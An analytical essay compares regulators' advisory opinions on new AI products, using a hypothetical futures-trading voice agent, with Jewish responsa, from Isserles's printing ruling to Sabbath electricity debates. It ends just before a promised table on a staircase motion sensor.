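# Advisory rulings on new uses of AI, compared with Jewish responsa

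## What responsa and regulators' advisory opinions are

An advisory opinion is a regulator's answer, given before any dispute, on how existing rules apply to a described activity. A responsum (plural responsa) is a scholar's written, reasoned answer to a practical question of Jewish law. Regulators have given such answers for decades, and rabbis for well over a thousand years. In both settings, someone facing a situation that the rules do not clearly cover describes it to an authority, who answers for that situation without changing the rules.

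AI products often raise questions of this kind. Suppose a firm builds a voice agent that talks customers through trades in futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something on a later date at a price fixed now. The regulator requires anyone who discusses trades with customers to pass an exam and register, a rule it wrote with telephone brokers in mind. The agent could probably pass the exam, but it has no licence that the regulator could take away. The rule may not apply to software at all, or it may forbid the product outright. The firm's lawyers can argue for either reading but cannot promise that the regulator will agree. The voice agent is a novel deployment, meaning a use of AI that rule-makers did not have in mind when they wrote the relevant rules.

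The regulator could amend the rule. An amendment binds everyone and settles the point, at least until the rule is amended again. But the process is slow, because a US agency normally has to publish a draft and consider the public's comments. The drafters must also find general wording for a kind of product when they may have seen only one example.

It could instead leave the matter to the courts. A judgment carries great weight, and judges reach it on real facts. But a court needs a dispute to rule on, so the firm has to launch first and somebody has to sue. If the parties settle, the question stays unanswered. A cautious firm may drop the product.

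General guidance needs less procedure than a rule, but it is not always quick. In December 2025, President Trump directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition, to issue a policy statement on state laws that require changes to the truthful outputs of AI models. The FTC then proposed a statement and gave the public until July 31, 2026, seven months after the order, to comment on the draft. Guidance this general also leaves many firms' questions unanswered. For example, a statement about conflicts between state and federal law would not tell the maker of a voice agent whether to register anyone.

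That leaves an answer to one firm about one product. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), the federal body that advises agencies on procedure, says in its recommendations *Individualized Guidance* (2024) that such answers "can be faster and less costly than other agency actions". ACUS gives no timings, but the claim is easy to believe, since a letter usually needs neither a comment period nor a plaintiff. But different officials may give inconsistent answers, some people lack equal access to the process, and those whom an answer affects may have little chance to speak before the agency gives it. Firms may also treat a letter addressed to somebody else as if it were binding, because they fear a penalty if they depart from it.

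### Halakhah and its responsa

Jewish law, or halakhah, covers ritual, family, commercial and ethical conduct, so it applies to loans as well as to the Sabbath. Later rabbis base their legal arguments on the Talmud, a compilation of rabbinic legal debate completed around the sixth or seventh century. The Talmud is hard to use as a rulebook because it records many disagreements and often leaves them unresolved. Medieval and later scholars therefore wrote codes, which set out the rules systematically by subject. The best known is the sixteenth-century *Shulhan Arukh*.

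*Artificial Intelligence can Imitate Rabbinic Rulings*, published by the Israeli rabbinic organisation Tzohar, distinguishes codes, which set out general laws, from responsa, in which a halakhic authority works out what those laws require in a particular situation. The asker may be a private person, a community or a local rabbi who finds the question too hard. The respondent is a decisor (Hebrew *posek*), a scholar whose rulings on halakhah others accept. Later decisors consult the published answers, and some of their conclusions enter later codes. A responsum can therefore become a precedent, an earlier decision that a later decision-maker must follow or at least address.

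For example, someone in the Spanish city of Burgos asked Asher ben Jehiel, a leading authority of the early fourteenth century, about imprisonment for debt. Asher replied that Talmudic law allows no arrest for debt, even where the debtor has pledged his own person as security. He added that the Spanish communities nevertheless had a custom of imprisoning a man who failed to pay his share of the royal tax and holding him until he paid.

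The Latin name *responsa* comes from Rome, where learned jurists' answers to legal questions, the *responsa prudentium*, counted as a source of written law. The Hebrew name for the genre is *she'elot u-teshuvot*, "questions and answers".

| Period | Dates | Who asked and who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Tannaitic | to about 200 CE | Rabbis answered by word of mouth. A tradition against writing down the law made letters rare, and no responsa survive. |
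| Talmudic | 3rd to 6th century | Scholars in Babylonia and the Land of Israel exchanged letters, of which the Talmud preserves traces. |
| Geonic | about 650 to the 11th century | Jews in distant countries wrote to the Geonim, the heads of the Babylonian academies. |
| Early medieval | 11th and 12th centuries | Communities turned to scholars nearer home, above all in Spain and France. |
| Later medieval | 13th and 14th centuries | Spanish and German authorities answered on a large scale. Solomon ben Adret of Barcelona left about 3,000 responsa. |
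| Early modern | 15th to 18th century | Scholars in Italy, Turkey, Germany and Poland dealt largely with legal disputes. |
| Modern | 19th century to the present | Decisors in Europe, America and Israel take up new machines and new medicine as well as the older subjects. |

Hundreds of thousands of responsa survive, in close to a thousand known collections. Bar-Ilan University in Israel gives online access to about 100,000 of them.

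The decline of the Babylonian academies in the eleventh century is the most important change in this history for a comparison with regulators. Under the Geonim, the system had something like a head office. Students and scholars debated incoming questions at a study assembly, the head of the academy announced his decision, and the leading members signed it. Once communities began writing to scholars in their own or a neighbouring country, no single office oversaw the answers. An asker who disliked one reply could seek a more favourable one elsewhere, which lawyers call forum shopping.

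The system still held together, largely because of a shared interpretive tradition, meaning the texts, training and standards of argument by which a community judges whether a reading of its rules is sound. In the twelfth century, Spanish scholars valued brevity and clear deduction, while French scholars enjoyed long dialectical arguments that were sometimes unclear. But both schools normally based a ruling on a passage of the Talmud, and each could follow and criticise the other's reading of it.

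Rabbis today only partly agree on method. Orthodox decisors extend the law to new situations but generally will not overturn a settled rule unless an earlier authority supports doing so. Conservative rabbis give precedent less weight and look to the rulings of a committee. Reform rabbis write responsa that are not binding.

### One product, three official answers

Regulators' terms are much less settled. ACUS lists advisory opinions, opinion letters and letters of interpretation as names for the same general kind of document, and includes the tax authority's private letter rulings and the securities regulator's no-action letters. The term "advisory opinion" is broader still in the Code of Federal Regulations, the official collection of US agencies' permanent rules. Its provisions for the Food and Drug Administration count even the preamble to a regulation as an advisory opinion, although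 a preamble doesn't answer a particular person's question. Because a document's name is a poor guide to its effect, it is safer to ask who has committed to what, and who may rely on it.

The voice agent for futures customers can serve as a test case. In the United States, it would come under the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures and similar contracts. *Requests for exemptive, no-action and interpretative letters*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines the commission's letters with unusual care. The registration rule and the replies that follow are invented, but the legal effects come from actual US regulations.

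Suppose first that the firm asks for an interpretive letter, a regulator's statement of what a rule means when applied to a described product or practice. The staff might reply that "anyone" in the registration rule means a human being, so the agent doesn't need to register. They might add that the employee who supervises the agent's calls must register, because that employee is discussing trades through it. The letter binds only the division of the Commission that issued it, and the commissioners remain free to read the rule differently. But people other than the asker may rely on it, so a rival with a similar agent could base its plans on the same reading.

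A no-action letter is a statement by a regulator or its staff that it does not intend to act against a described activity. Here the staff might write that they will not recommend enforcement if the firm launches the agent, provided that a registered broker can take over any call and the firm keeps recordings. The staff can say this without deciding whether the agent breaks the rule. Again the letter binds only the issuing division, and this time only the firm it names may rely on it. The rival learns something about the staff's attitude but gets no protection.

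The futures regulator's rule on letters has no separate category of advisory opinion, so this example assumes that the firm could use the Federal Trade Commission's procedure. That procedure, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *General Procedures*, lets any person or company ask about a course of action it proposes to take. The commissioners might then reply that the voice agent, run as the firm describes, complies with the registration rule. This opinion would be more useful to the firm than a staff view on one word or a promise of restraint, because it would cover the whole plan and come from the head of the agency. The Commission may revoke its advice later, but it protects those who relied on the advice in good faith. It still matters who signs the opinion, because the FTC distinguishes the Commission's opinions from its staff's, and most come from the staff.

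An exemptive letter differs from all of these. The futures regulator's staff use power delegated by the Commission to release the firm from a specific rule, and the release binds the Commission itself. This is closer to amending the law slightly for one firm than to explaining what the law is.

Much of the practical value of these documents comes from reliance, the protection given to a person who followed an official answer that later proves wrong or is withdrawn. The extent of this protection varies by agency. In the Code of Federal Regulations, *Reliance on advisory opinions* lets a person who did not request a Federal Election Commission opinion rely on it if his own activity is "indistinguishable in all its material aspects" from the one the Commission considered. ACUS suggests that agencies weigh, among other things, how complete the asker's information was, whether facts or law have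 changed since, and whether refusing protection would cause serious hardship. Even where a firm has no right to rely on an opinion, ACUS suggests that agencies reduce the harm to it, for instance by waiving a penalty or enforcing only for the future.

These tests are somewhat harder to apply to software. If the firm asks about its agent in January and replaces the underlying model in March, it is hard to know whether the letter still describes the product. The futures regulator requires the firm to promptly report any material change in the facts, but somebody has to decide which changes are material. An update that alters how the agent handles a nervous customer may look trivial to the engineers who made it.

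The same regulator requires askers to identify themselves and describe a real proposal, since staff will not answer hypothetical questions. Someone who knows the facts must certify them. The request must also cite earlier public letters on similar facts, including those unfavorable to the asker, and discuss any contrary legal authority. Rabbis have been more willing to answer hypothetical questions, and many early responsa deal with purely theoretical points. In a responsum, the scholar who answers does most of the searching through earlier authorities.

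Advisory opinions and responsa have similar standards for which questions deserve an answer. One ground on which the FTC will consider a request is that it raises a substantial or novel question with no clear precedent. In 2026 its consumer protection bureau opened another channel for "genuine ambiguities" in its rules, with replies that it may publish. The business news site CFO Dive reported that staff would turn away questions that existing guidance readily answers. A halakhic text quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and The Future of The Rabbinate*, on Sefaria, an online library of Jewish sources, defines ruling as deciding something new to the asker, which excludes applying well-known law to an obvious case. Parisi (2025), in *Unlocking the Federal Trade Commission's Advisory Opinions*, regards the older FTC procedure as underused.

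### Where the comparison comes from

Writers on halakhah and AI have mostly addressed questions other than how responsa compare with regulators' letters. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Nevins summarises his responsum on how halakhah should treat autonomous machines, which a committee of Conservative rabbis approved in June 2019. Tzohar asks whether a machine could give halakhic rulings. The comparison here is analytical and does not rest on a proposal by any regulator or rabbi. Its usefulness depends on how well the details match.

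The closest existing debate is about whether halakhah can keep up with AI at all. Moshe Koppel, an Israeli computer scientist, argued that several features of traditional Judaism would help its adherents through the upheaval, especially the Sabbath rest from machines. *Keeping Kosher in the Age of AI* (2024), a reply in Mosaic, an American magazine of Jewish ideas, doubts that the usual method will work for AI. Decisors absorb a new technology by fitting it into existing categories, which takes some social consensus, and that consensus forms slowly. AI may upset the categories faster than consensus can form. Decisors would then have to ask why a rule exists, not only how it applies, and the community may split over the answer.

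Mosaic's *Jews Aren't Loud Enough about AI* (2024) raises a related worry, taken partly from the legal scholar Chaim Saiman, that a sophisticated legal answer to a new technology can hide the moral principle at stake as easily as express it. As evidence, the essay notes that rulings on the Sabbath and on kosher food developed very differently over the last century. It suggests that this is probably because Jews broadly agree on what the Sabbath is for, but not on what the dietary laws are for. This is an interpretation, and other causes may have played a part, but it is directly relevant to regulators. Officials deciding whether a voice agent needs a broker's registration will get little help from the wording of a rule written for people. They need a view of what registration is meant to achieve, and they cannot assume that the firm, its customers and the next commissioners will share it.

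## How a rabbinic answer is reasoned and becomes precedent

In 1550 Meir Katzenellenbogen, a rabbi in Padua, asked Moses Isserles, a much younger rabbi in Krakow, to stop Jews from buying a rival edition of a book Katzenellenbogen had just published. Isserles's reply, number 10 in his collected responsa, shows how a rabbi decides a case about a trade for which he has no rules. Printing was about a century old, and the Talmudic law of competition dealt with craftsmen who shared a local market.

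### A quarrel between printers

The book was the *Mishneh Torah*, the code of Jewish law that Moses Maimonides wrote in the twelfth century. According to Netanel's *Commentary on Rema Ruling re Maharam of Padua*, Katzenellenbogen corrected the earlier printings, added medieval commentaries and some of his own notes, and apparently paid for the edition himself. Venice did not allow Jews to print, so he needed a Christian partner. He approached Marc Antonio Giustiniani, who had a near monopoly on Hebrew printing in the city, but they could not agree, so he took the work to a new press run by Alvise Bragadini. Giustiniani then issued his own *Mishneh Torah*. He copied Katzenellenbogen's notes, called them worthless in his introduction, and announced a price one gold coin lower.

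A Venetian nobleman was unlikely to answer a summons from a rabbinic court in Poland, so Katzenellenbogen asked for a responsum instead of suing. Isserles therefore heard only Katzenellenbogen's side, and the two men had family ties. An agency that gives advice also relies on the asker's account, but it normally wouldn't let an official handle a relative's request.

Isserles first had to decide whether halakhah applied to a Christian printer. He held that it did, at least in business with Jews, through Noahide law, the rules that halakhah treats as binding on all humanity. He knew that the courts of the day might not accept this. Morasha's *concorrenza sleale in editoria*, an Italian summary of the responsum, notes that he stated the position anyway, if only in theory.

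Isserles then turned to competition. In the Talmud, the third-century sage Rav Huna holds that a man who runs a mill may stop a newcomer from opening another beside it, because the newcomer cuts off his livelihood. This view would have supported Katzenellenbogen, but Rav Huna was in the minority, and the accepted rule permits competition. Isserles conceded this and found an exception within the majority's rule in *Avi'asaf*, a work by the German scholar Eliezer ben Joel ha-Levi (1140–1225). In its example, Reuven has a mill at the closed end of a dead-end alley, and Shimon sets one up at the open end, so that every customer must pass Shimon's door to reach Reuven. Reuven may keep Shimon out because Shimon's mill is certain to hurt his business, while an ordinary competitor's only might.

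Isserles reasoned that the price cut had the same effect as the alley. "Who will see this and not come to buy from him?" he asked, adding that Giustiniani could sell cheaply because he was one of the richest men in the country. Katzenellenbogen faced ruin if his books did not sell, and Isserles thought Giustiniani had printed his edition out of spite, to exhaust his rival's money.

The analogy is clever but imperfect. A dead end is a physical feature of a street, while almost any discount draws customers away from another seller. If a lower price were enough to make the damage certain, the exception would leave little of the rule that permits competition. Isserles's remarks about wealth and spite keep the exception narrow, provided they are part of his reasoning and not incidental.

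Separately, Isserles argued that a law book with errors leads its readers to permit what the law forbids. He trusted Katzenellenbogen's proofreading more than that of a printer who was after money.

Isserles's order barred Jews in Poland, on pain of ostracism and excommunication, from buying or owning any recently printed *Mishneh Torah* except Katzenellenbogen's until that edition sold out. Isserles had no authority over the rival printer, so he addressed the buyers, and he protected Katzenellenbogen's investment only while it was at risk. The rabbis of Rome had instead set a fixed term in 1518, banning the reprinting of three Hebrew grammars for ten years. Netanel's *Commentary on Rabbinic Reprinting Ban for Eliyahu Bakhur, Rome (1518)* traces the model for that ban to the book privileges of the popes and of Venice.

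Giustiniani retaliated by hiring a convert from Judaism to search Katzenellenbogen's notes for passages offensive to the Church, which he took to the papal authorities. The case rallied opponents of Hebrew books in general. In 1553 the Roman Inquisition burned the Talmud in Rome, and the pope ordered the same throughout the Catholic world. Netanel thinks the dispute probably contributed, though he is not certain of a direct link.

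### What a later judge may take from a case

Later rabbis disagreed about what the ruling had decided. Netanel reports that most of them thought Giustiniani's fault was planning to ruin Katzenellenbogen by selling at a loss, which was certain to do immediate harm. On that reading, a publisher who sells a competing edition at an ordinary price does nothing wrong. Someone who remembered only that Isserles had banned a reprint would infer a much broader rule.

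Isserles's ruling is still in use. In 1998 a rabbinic court in Bnei Brak, an ultra-Orthodox city in Israel, answered a petition from Microsoft by condemning people who copy software and sell it cheaply. Netanel (2016), in his *Introduction to From Maimonides to Microsoft*, sees Isserles's reasoning in the edict. Because the judges classed the offence as wrongful competition and mentioned the low price, it is unclear whether copying a program for one's own use is forbidden. The category had already broadened a great deal by then. Its Hebrew name, *hassagat gevul*, first referred to moving a neighbour's boundary stones to take his land (Jewish Virtual Library, *Hassagat Gevul*).

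*Judaism and AI Design Ethics Part 2*, an essay in the American community newspaper Jewish Vues, extends the precedent to AI. Isserles could not control the printers, so he turned to their customers. The essay argues that observant Jews, who likewise cannot control AI companies, should insist on systems with a trusted certificate, like the ones on kosher food. This is a fair point about tactics. But the essay presents the choice made by the printers' customers as voluntary, whereas Isserles threatened them with excommunication. It also leaves out the price cut that his argument about competition depended on.

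The rabbis of the Talmud anticipated that students might misapply a ruling. Under Bava Batra 130b, a student may not derive the law from a theoretical discussion, or from a decision he has seen his teacher give, unless the teacher tells him that the rule is meant for practice. Once he has asked and been told this, he may go on ruling accordingly. Washofsky, a Reform scholar of halakhah (Jewish law), explains in *Re-examining progressive halakhah* that an observer may misunderstand the reason behind a decision. He infers that early rulings usually came without the kind of argument that would have let others apply them elsewhere.

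In one example from the Talmud, some gardeners left their spades with an old woman every evening. One day they left them with a fellow gardener, who wanted to go to a party and passed them on to the old woman. Somebody stole the spades, and the gardeners demanded compensation. The sage Rav ruled that their colleague owed nothing. People concluded that Rav thought anyone looking after another person's property may hand it to a third party without taking on extra liability. Rav Hisda explained that Rav had never stated such a rule. Rav had ruled this way because these gardeners had always trusted the old woman with their spades, so they could hardly object to her now.

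Rava, a fourth-century sage, applied the same caution to his own judgments, again in Bava Batra. If his pupils found a flaw in one during his lifetime, they should not tear it up but bring it to him, because he might have a reason they had missed. If he had none, he would retract the judgment. After his death they should not tear it up, because he might have had an answer they could no longer hear, but they should not learn from it either, because a judge can rely only on what his own eyes see.

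A responsum avoids much of this difficulty because the scholar is answering a question about a real case, intends the answer to be followed in practice, and gives his reasons. For this reason, most halakhic scholars prefer a responsum to a code when the two conflict, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *Ma'aseh*, an encyclopaedia article on law derived from cases. Jacob Moelin, a German authority of the early fifteenth century, explained that the writers of codes had not reached their conclusions while deciding a concrete case. By the same standard, a regulator's letter that gives a result without reasons is of little use to anyone except the firm that received it.

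Even a fully reasoned responsum does not bind the next judge. The encyclopaedia article borrows the New Zealand jurist John Salmond's distinction between loose and strict precedent. In the loose sense, lawyers report and cite earlier decisions and expect courts to follow them, while in the strict sense, which English courts adopted in the nineteenth century, courts must follow them. Halakhah has precedent only in the loose sense, partly because a judgment is not wholly final even between the original parties, since new evidence can reopen it. (Courts dealt with this by having the parties declare beforehand that they had no more evidence.) If a decision can be reopened for the original parties, it can hardly bind a judge in another case. Halakhah also treats disagreement between scholars as legitimate and even desirable, so long as each argues from the Talmud.

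Most scholars hold this view, including Menachem Elon, the Israeli judge who wrote *Jewish Law*, the standard history of the subject. Washofsky quotes them but disagrees, arguing in *Taking Precedent Seriously* that observant Jews identify the correct law by the consensus of recognised authorities, and that this consensus limits what a decisor can derive from the sources. The disagreement is partly about what to count as precedent. A single responsum binds nobody, so Elon probably describes the theory better. But a decisor who departs from an agreed line of responsa may find that nobody follows him, so Washofsky's account is probably closer to the practice.

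Rabbis sometimes depart from precedent. In 1860 Joseph Saul Nathanson of Lemberg ruled that authors have a property right in their works, a stronger claim than protection from unfair competition. The commentary on his ruling in Primary Sources on Copyright, an online archive, finds no earlier rabbinic authority for it and suggests that he drew on the secular copyright laws he knew. He argued that the Torah, being perfect, could not protect authors less than other nations' laws did.

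### Later scholars and second opinions

When a new ruling contradicts an old one, halakhah generally favours the later scholar, even though the tradition regards each generation as inferior to the one before. Asher ben Jehiel, who answered the question from Burgos about debtors, reasoned that the later scholar knows the arguments of both his predecessors and his contemporaries and has weighed them against each other. Asher therefore held that a judge who ruled without knowing the earlier authorities must give up his decision once he learns of them and sees his mistake. But a judge who has studied them and can support his own view with proofs that his contemporaries accept may contradict even the Geonim on any matter that the Talmud leaves open.

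The presumption in favour of later scholars depends on their having known the earlier opinions. Isserles wrote in a gloss on the *Shulhan Arukh* (Hoshen Mishpat 25:2) that a judge should follow later decisors when they reject an earlier opinion that appears in well-known books. But if a responsum by one of the Geonim comes to light that had not been in circulation, the judge need not follow later scholars who ruled the other way, because they may never have seen it and might have changed their minds if they had.

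These rules help a judge choose among opinions, but they do not stop an asker from shopping for the answer he wants. The Talmud addresses this in the tractate Avodah Zarah (7a). A person who has asked one scholar and been told that something is forbidden may not ask another in order to get permission. If two scholars are present and disagree, he follows the one who is greater in wisdom and number, and if neither is greater he follows the stricter. Another opinion on the same page lets him follow the more lenient scholar if the rule is only rabbinic.

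Taken literally, this would protect a bad first answer from any correction. Isserles read it less strictly in a gloss on another part of the *Shulhan Arukh* (Yoreh De'ah 242:31). The asker may approach a second scholar if he discloses the first ruling. The second scholar may permit what the first prohibited if the first made a plain error, but not merely because he would have weighed the arguments differently. He may always try to persuade his colleague to withdraw the ruling. These limits apply only to the original case, so when a similar one comes up, the second scholar can decide it as he thinks right.

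Nobody keeps a register of questions, so the rule depends on the asker's honesty. The futures regulator similarly requires firms to cite earlier letters that go against them, but it can check its own files. A rabbi in another town usually had no way to check the asker's account, though an asker who wanted to obey the law had little reason to deceive him.

### How a scholar comes to be asked

These rules don't determine which scholars' answers count. There has been no central authority since the Babylonian academies declined, so how far a ruling spreads depends, according to Netanel, on its author's reputation, the force of his argument, his position and sometimes his sectarian affiliation.

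Isserles's early career shows that a request for a ruling can help create the authority it presupposes. He was between twenty and thirty in 1550, when Katzenellenbogen, a far more senior man, turned to him. Katzenellenbogen chose him partly because of their family and intellectual ties and partly because Poland, with between half and two-thirds of the world's Jews, was where the customers were. YIVO Encyclopedia's *Isserles, Mosheh ben Yisra'el* dates his fame as a legal scholar from this ban. A post such as rabbi of Krakow carries power in only one city. Rabbis in Amsterdam or Jerusalem cite Isserles four centuries later because they or their own teachers found his arguments good.

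The rabbis list "attendance on the sages" among the ways of acquiring the Torah, and they rank service to a scholar above study. A pupil who serves a scholar sees him handle real questions, including ones where the obvious source turns out to be irrelevant. One pupil of Meir of Rothenburg, the leading German authority of the thirteenth century, compiled a book largely from what he had watched his teacher do. Scholars knew their pupils were watching. Rabbi Ishmael explained his strictness over a detail of prayer by saying that his pupils might see him and fix the law for generations.

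In the twelfth century, Joseph ibn Migash, head of the academy at Lucena in Spain, was asked whether a man could give rulings if he had read many responsa of the Geonim but had never studied the Talmud properly with a teacher. Ibn Migash replied, in responsum 114, that such a man was better qualified to rule than many who had set themselves up as judges. He wanted to restrain those who relied on their own reading of the Talmud, because he thought nobody alive was learned enough to do that safely, and they might misread it and never find out. A man who followed the Geonim was relying on a competent court, even when he did not understand its reasons.

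This is a weaker argument against apprenticeship than it seems, because Ibn Migash was comparing two kinds of unqualified judge, and the one who reads responsa is safe only while the books contain his case. A code passage quoted on Sefaria makes a similar distinction. According to one opinion, a pupil whose teacher is still alive may repeat what earlier authorities wrote, but may not draw his own comparisons between one matter and another. Isserles drew such a comparison when he reasoned from the alley to the price list. Maimonides's son Abraham thought that the Talmud records so many cases so that scholars who return to them often will learn to weigh an argument, and that they should not copy the results.

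### The quarrel over codes

If a good ruling takes such long training, a book of ready answers seems either indispensable or dangerous. Jewish Virtual Library's *Codification of Law* explains why sixteenth-century rabbis argued for each view.

Joseph Karo left Spain as a child around the time of the expulsion of 1492 and eventually settled in Safed, in Galilee. Refugees had carried their local customs into one another's towns, and he complained that the one Torah had turned into innumerable Torahs. He spent twenty years on the *Beit Yosef*, which collects the sources and opinions on every subject then in practice, and another twelve revising it. To reach decisions he used something like a voting rule:

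- Where Isaac Alfasi, Maimonides and Asher ben Jehiel had dealt with a question, he followed the majority of the three, unless most other scholars disagreed and custom was against them.
- Where only two of them had discussed it and they differed, he brought in five more named authorities and counted again.
- Where none of them had discussed it, he went by the majority of the famous scholars.

Karo admitted that the proper method was to test each opinion against the Talmud, but there were too many rules for that. He then condensed the results into the *Shulhan Arukh*, which gives conclusions without sources or names. He divided it into thirty portions so that a reader could finish it every month.

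Isserles was an unlikely ally for Karo, because his teacher, Shalom Shakhna, opposed writing codes at all. Since the law follows later authorities, Shakhna feared that judges would treat the newest code as the last word and stop using their own judgment. Isserles was already working on a digest when Karo's *Beit Yosef* reached him, and he nearly gave up. He continued partly because Karo had neglected many scholars of Germany and Poland. Karo also decided the law by a vote among three men, the last of whom died in the fourteenth century, and this seemed to Isserles to reverse the rule about later authorities. He eventually accepted Karo's format and added glosses to the *Shulhan Arukh* giving the northern opinions and customs. He deliberately spoiled the uniformity Karo wanted, because he meant judges to know that other views existed, and he allowed them to depart even from his own conclusions.

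Solomon Luria, another Polish rabbi, shared Karo's concern about the spread of conflicting rulings but rejected his solution. He regarded counting authorities as mere "compromise". In his view, no later scholar could settle a question by reputation alone, and a decisor had to examine all the opinions in the light of the Talmud. Luria wrote his own work this way, covering sixteen tractates, of which seven survive. His method may well have been the right one, but it took a great deal of labour, as Karo had said.

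Hayyim ben Bezalel's objection was more fundamental, because he did not want uniformity. He wrote that people's wisdom differs by nature, as their faces do. He held that conflicting opinions are all words of the living God, and that they let a judge fit his decision to the circumstances. He also expected that the easier digests made study, the lazier people would become about older books. His brother Judah Loeb thought it better for a judge to work through the sources and occasionally make a mistake than to take a correct ruling blindly from one book.

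The *Shulhan Arukh* became the accepted code, but with commentaries that met some of these complaints. Joshua Falk, a pupil of both Luria and Isserles, saw judges ruling from it without understanding it. He wrote a commentary on its civil law that gives the sources and competing opinions for each paragraph, and he declared it forbidden to rule from the code without the commentary. Others wrote similar commentaries on the remaining parts. The massacres that began in Ukraine in 1648 also contributed to the code's success, because they destroyed many communities and centres of learning, and the survivors already had a finished code to use. Fram, in *The Codification of Jewish Law on the Cusp of Modernity*, judges that a "methodologically problematic" work prevailed while more sophisticated ones became works of reference. Morsel-Eisenberg (2024) closely connects the *Shulhan Arukh* with the history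 of printing and of organising knowledge, which may help to explain why ease of use mattered so much.

### Searching the responsa

The quarrel was partly about access, and computers have changed access more than any legal code did. Work on a searchable collection began in 1963 at the Weizmann Institute in Israel and later moved to Bar-Ilan University. A CD appeared in 1991, according to Globes' *Bar Ilan University "Responsa Project" goes online*, and an internet version followed. The texts are linked, so a reader can go from a responsum to the Talmudic passage it cites. According to The Forward's *A Wikipedia for Jews*, the responsa had been accessible to scholars who knew which volume to open, and now anyone could consult them.

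Bar-Ilan University says its database now holds 100,000 rulings. This is evidently a round figure, since Globes' *Bar Ilan University's Responsa Project wins Israel Prize* gave the same one in 2007, along with a total of 160 million words for the whole database. The University of Bern's library counts over 400 volumes of responsa in it. That is a large share of the known collections, but many surviving responsa are missing from it, so a search that finds nothing does not prove that nobody has answered the question.

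Search also puts some strain on the older rules. A decisor can less easily claim not to have seen an earlier ruling, and Isserles's exception for later scholars who lacked a text should apply less often to anything in the database. The ban on seeking a second opinion was made for people who ask scholars, so it may not cover someone who searches a thousand years of answers for a lenient one. Ibn Migash's reader of responsa was once unusual, but anyone with a database subscription can now be one.

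The database is less helpful for finding analogies like the one Isserles drew between mills and books. A search for printing terms would not have found *Avi'asaf*. Isserles had to know already that the price cut resembled the case of a mill at the mouth of an alley.

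## Electricity and brain death: rabbinic rulings on two new technologies

Isserles used one analogy to settle a dispute about books. Rabbis ruling on the electric switch proposed at least six and never agreed on one, although nearly all Orthodox rabbis came to the same practical answer. Rabbis later disagreed on the practical answer as well when they had to decide whether a patient on a ventilator was dead.

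### Why flipping a switch might count as work

The Torah forbids *melakhah*, roughly "creative work", on the Sabbath, but it gives only a few examples. The rabbis worked out thirty-nine categories, including lighting a fire, cooking, building and writing. They connected these with the building of the tabernacle, the Israelites' portable sanctuary. The rabbis also added restrictions on their own authority, so a rabbi ruling on an act has to decide whether it breaks a biblical prohibition or only a rabbinic one. Almost nothing less than a danger to life overrides a biblical prohibition, while illness, suffering or sometimes a heavy loss may override a rabbinic one.

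The Talmud does not mention electricity, so decisors argued from resemblance. Broyde and Jachter (1991), two American Orthodox rabbis, surveyed their theories.

The first question was about the incandescent bulb, which heats a metal filament until it glows. Maimonides had classed heating iron to temper it in water as lighting a fire, while his twelfth-century critic Abraham ben David thought it was closer to cooking. Most decisors concluded that, on either view, switching on a bulb on the Sabbath breaks a biblical prohibition. Shlomo Goren, later a chief rabbi of Israel, disagreed in two essays of 1949. He argued that metal does not burn but absorbs energy, gives it off and returns to its earlier state, and that Maimonides was speaking only of someone who means to temper the metal. Goren still thought a rabbinic prohibition applied.

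A fan has no glowing filament, so a ban on fans needs another basis. Avraham Karelitz, known as the Hazon Ish after his main work, proposed the Sabbath prohibition on building. He reasoned that closing a circuit turns a useless wire into a working one, much as a craftsman assembles an object from parts. This would make switching on any appliance a biblical offence.

Yitzhak Schmelkes, a nineteenth-century rabbi, had suggested a milder prohibition. The Talmud forbids infusing a garment with scent on the Sabbath because doing so creates something new, and Schmelkes thought that sending current into an appliance did the same. His theory also covers every appliance, but the prohibition is only rabbinic. Others objected to sparks in the switch, extra fuel burned at the power station, or the warming of the wires. Some compared switching on an appliance to the last hammer blow that finishes a product.

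### One practice, several reasons

Shlomo Zalman Auerbach, a leading Jerusalem authority on Jewish law, rejected all of these theories except the one about fire. He argued that closing a circuit is like closing a door, which nobody counts as building because people open and shut doors all day. He considered the ban on scenting clothes narrow and listed other new things that the rabbis had never forbidden. As for the power station, he argued that when one person turns an appliance on, somebody else is probably turning one off.

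He concluded that electricity breaks no Sabbath law unless it produces heat or light. Yet he permitted it only in urgent need, because he feared that people would go on to switch on incandescent bulbs. He also thought that observant Jews should ordinarily act as if Schmelkes were right, keeping a tradition that rabbis had approved almost unanimously, even though he considered its premises mistaken.

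Nevins (2012), in *The Use of Electrical and Electronic Devices on Shabbat*, suspects that the result Auerbach wanted also shaped his view of fire. Auerbach had to read Maimonides's phrase about tempering iron as a measure of temperature, when it more naturally describes the smith's purpose. He also wrote that if hot metal were not fire, then cooking on an electric element would not be cooking. This shows that Auerbach was considering the consequences, though it doesn't prove Nevins's suspicion.

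Followers of Karelitz, Schmelkes and Auerbach therefore all leave the fan alone on the Sabbath, although their theories differ. The custom is even stricter than the theories require. Observant households normally don't turn down a solid-state appliance that is already running, though Broyde and Jachter knew of no authority who forbids it.

Rabbis disagreed about using electricity on festivals, when halakhah allows people to transfer an existing flame. Moroccan and Egyptian rabbis generally permitted it until the mid-twentieth century. Ovadia Yosef, a leading Sephardi legal authority, held that the law followed the stricter majority, but he advised against harshly rebuking people who switched on lights on a festival, since many congregations did so with their rabbis' approval.

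The choice of theory matters most when somebody needs an exception. Members of a kibbutz once asked Rabbi Shmuel David whether they could telephone a vet on the Sabbath, because a disease was killing their chickens. He allowed it, provided they used the telephone in an unusual manner. He reasoned that Auerbach was probably right that the call broke no law, and that even on Schmelkes's theory the prohibition was only rabbinic. He also considered that the animals were suffering and that the kibbutz depended on them for income. He could hardly have reached this answer under Karelitz's theory. *Electricity and Electrical Appliances*, part of the Orthodox handbook Peninei Halakha, adopts a similar approach as a general policy. It treats electricity as a biblical prohibition by default, and as a rabbinic one in times of need when there are further grounds for leniency.

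Outside this consensus, Nevins argues that no general ban on circuits is justified. The Conservative movement's law committee approved his responsum in 2012 by a vote of 17 to 2, with 2 abstentions. He still forbids using electricity to cook or to heat air and water, and he classes storing digital data as writing. *The Use of Electricity on Shabbat* (2025), a responsum that follows the view of its writer's father, also holds that electricity in itself is no problem, and adds that LED lights do not heat.

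### A sensor on the stairs

Suppose a block of flats installs a motion sensor on its staircase. On Friday night a resident walks down, the sensor detects her, and an LED lamp comes on for a minute. The answers in the table are inferences from the theories, not published rulings. They assume that she counts as the one who turned on the lamp.

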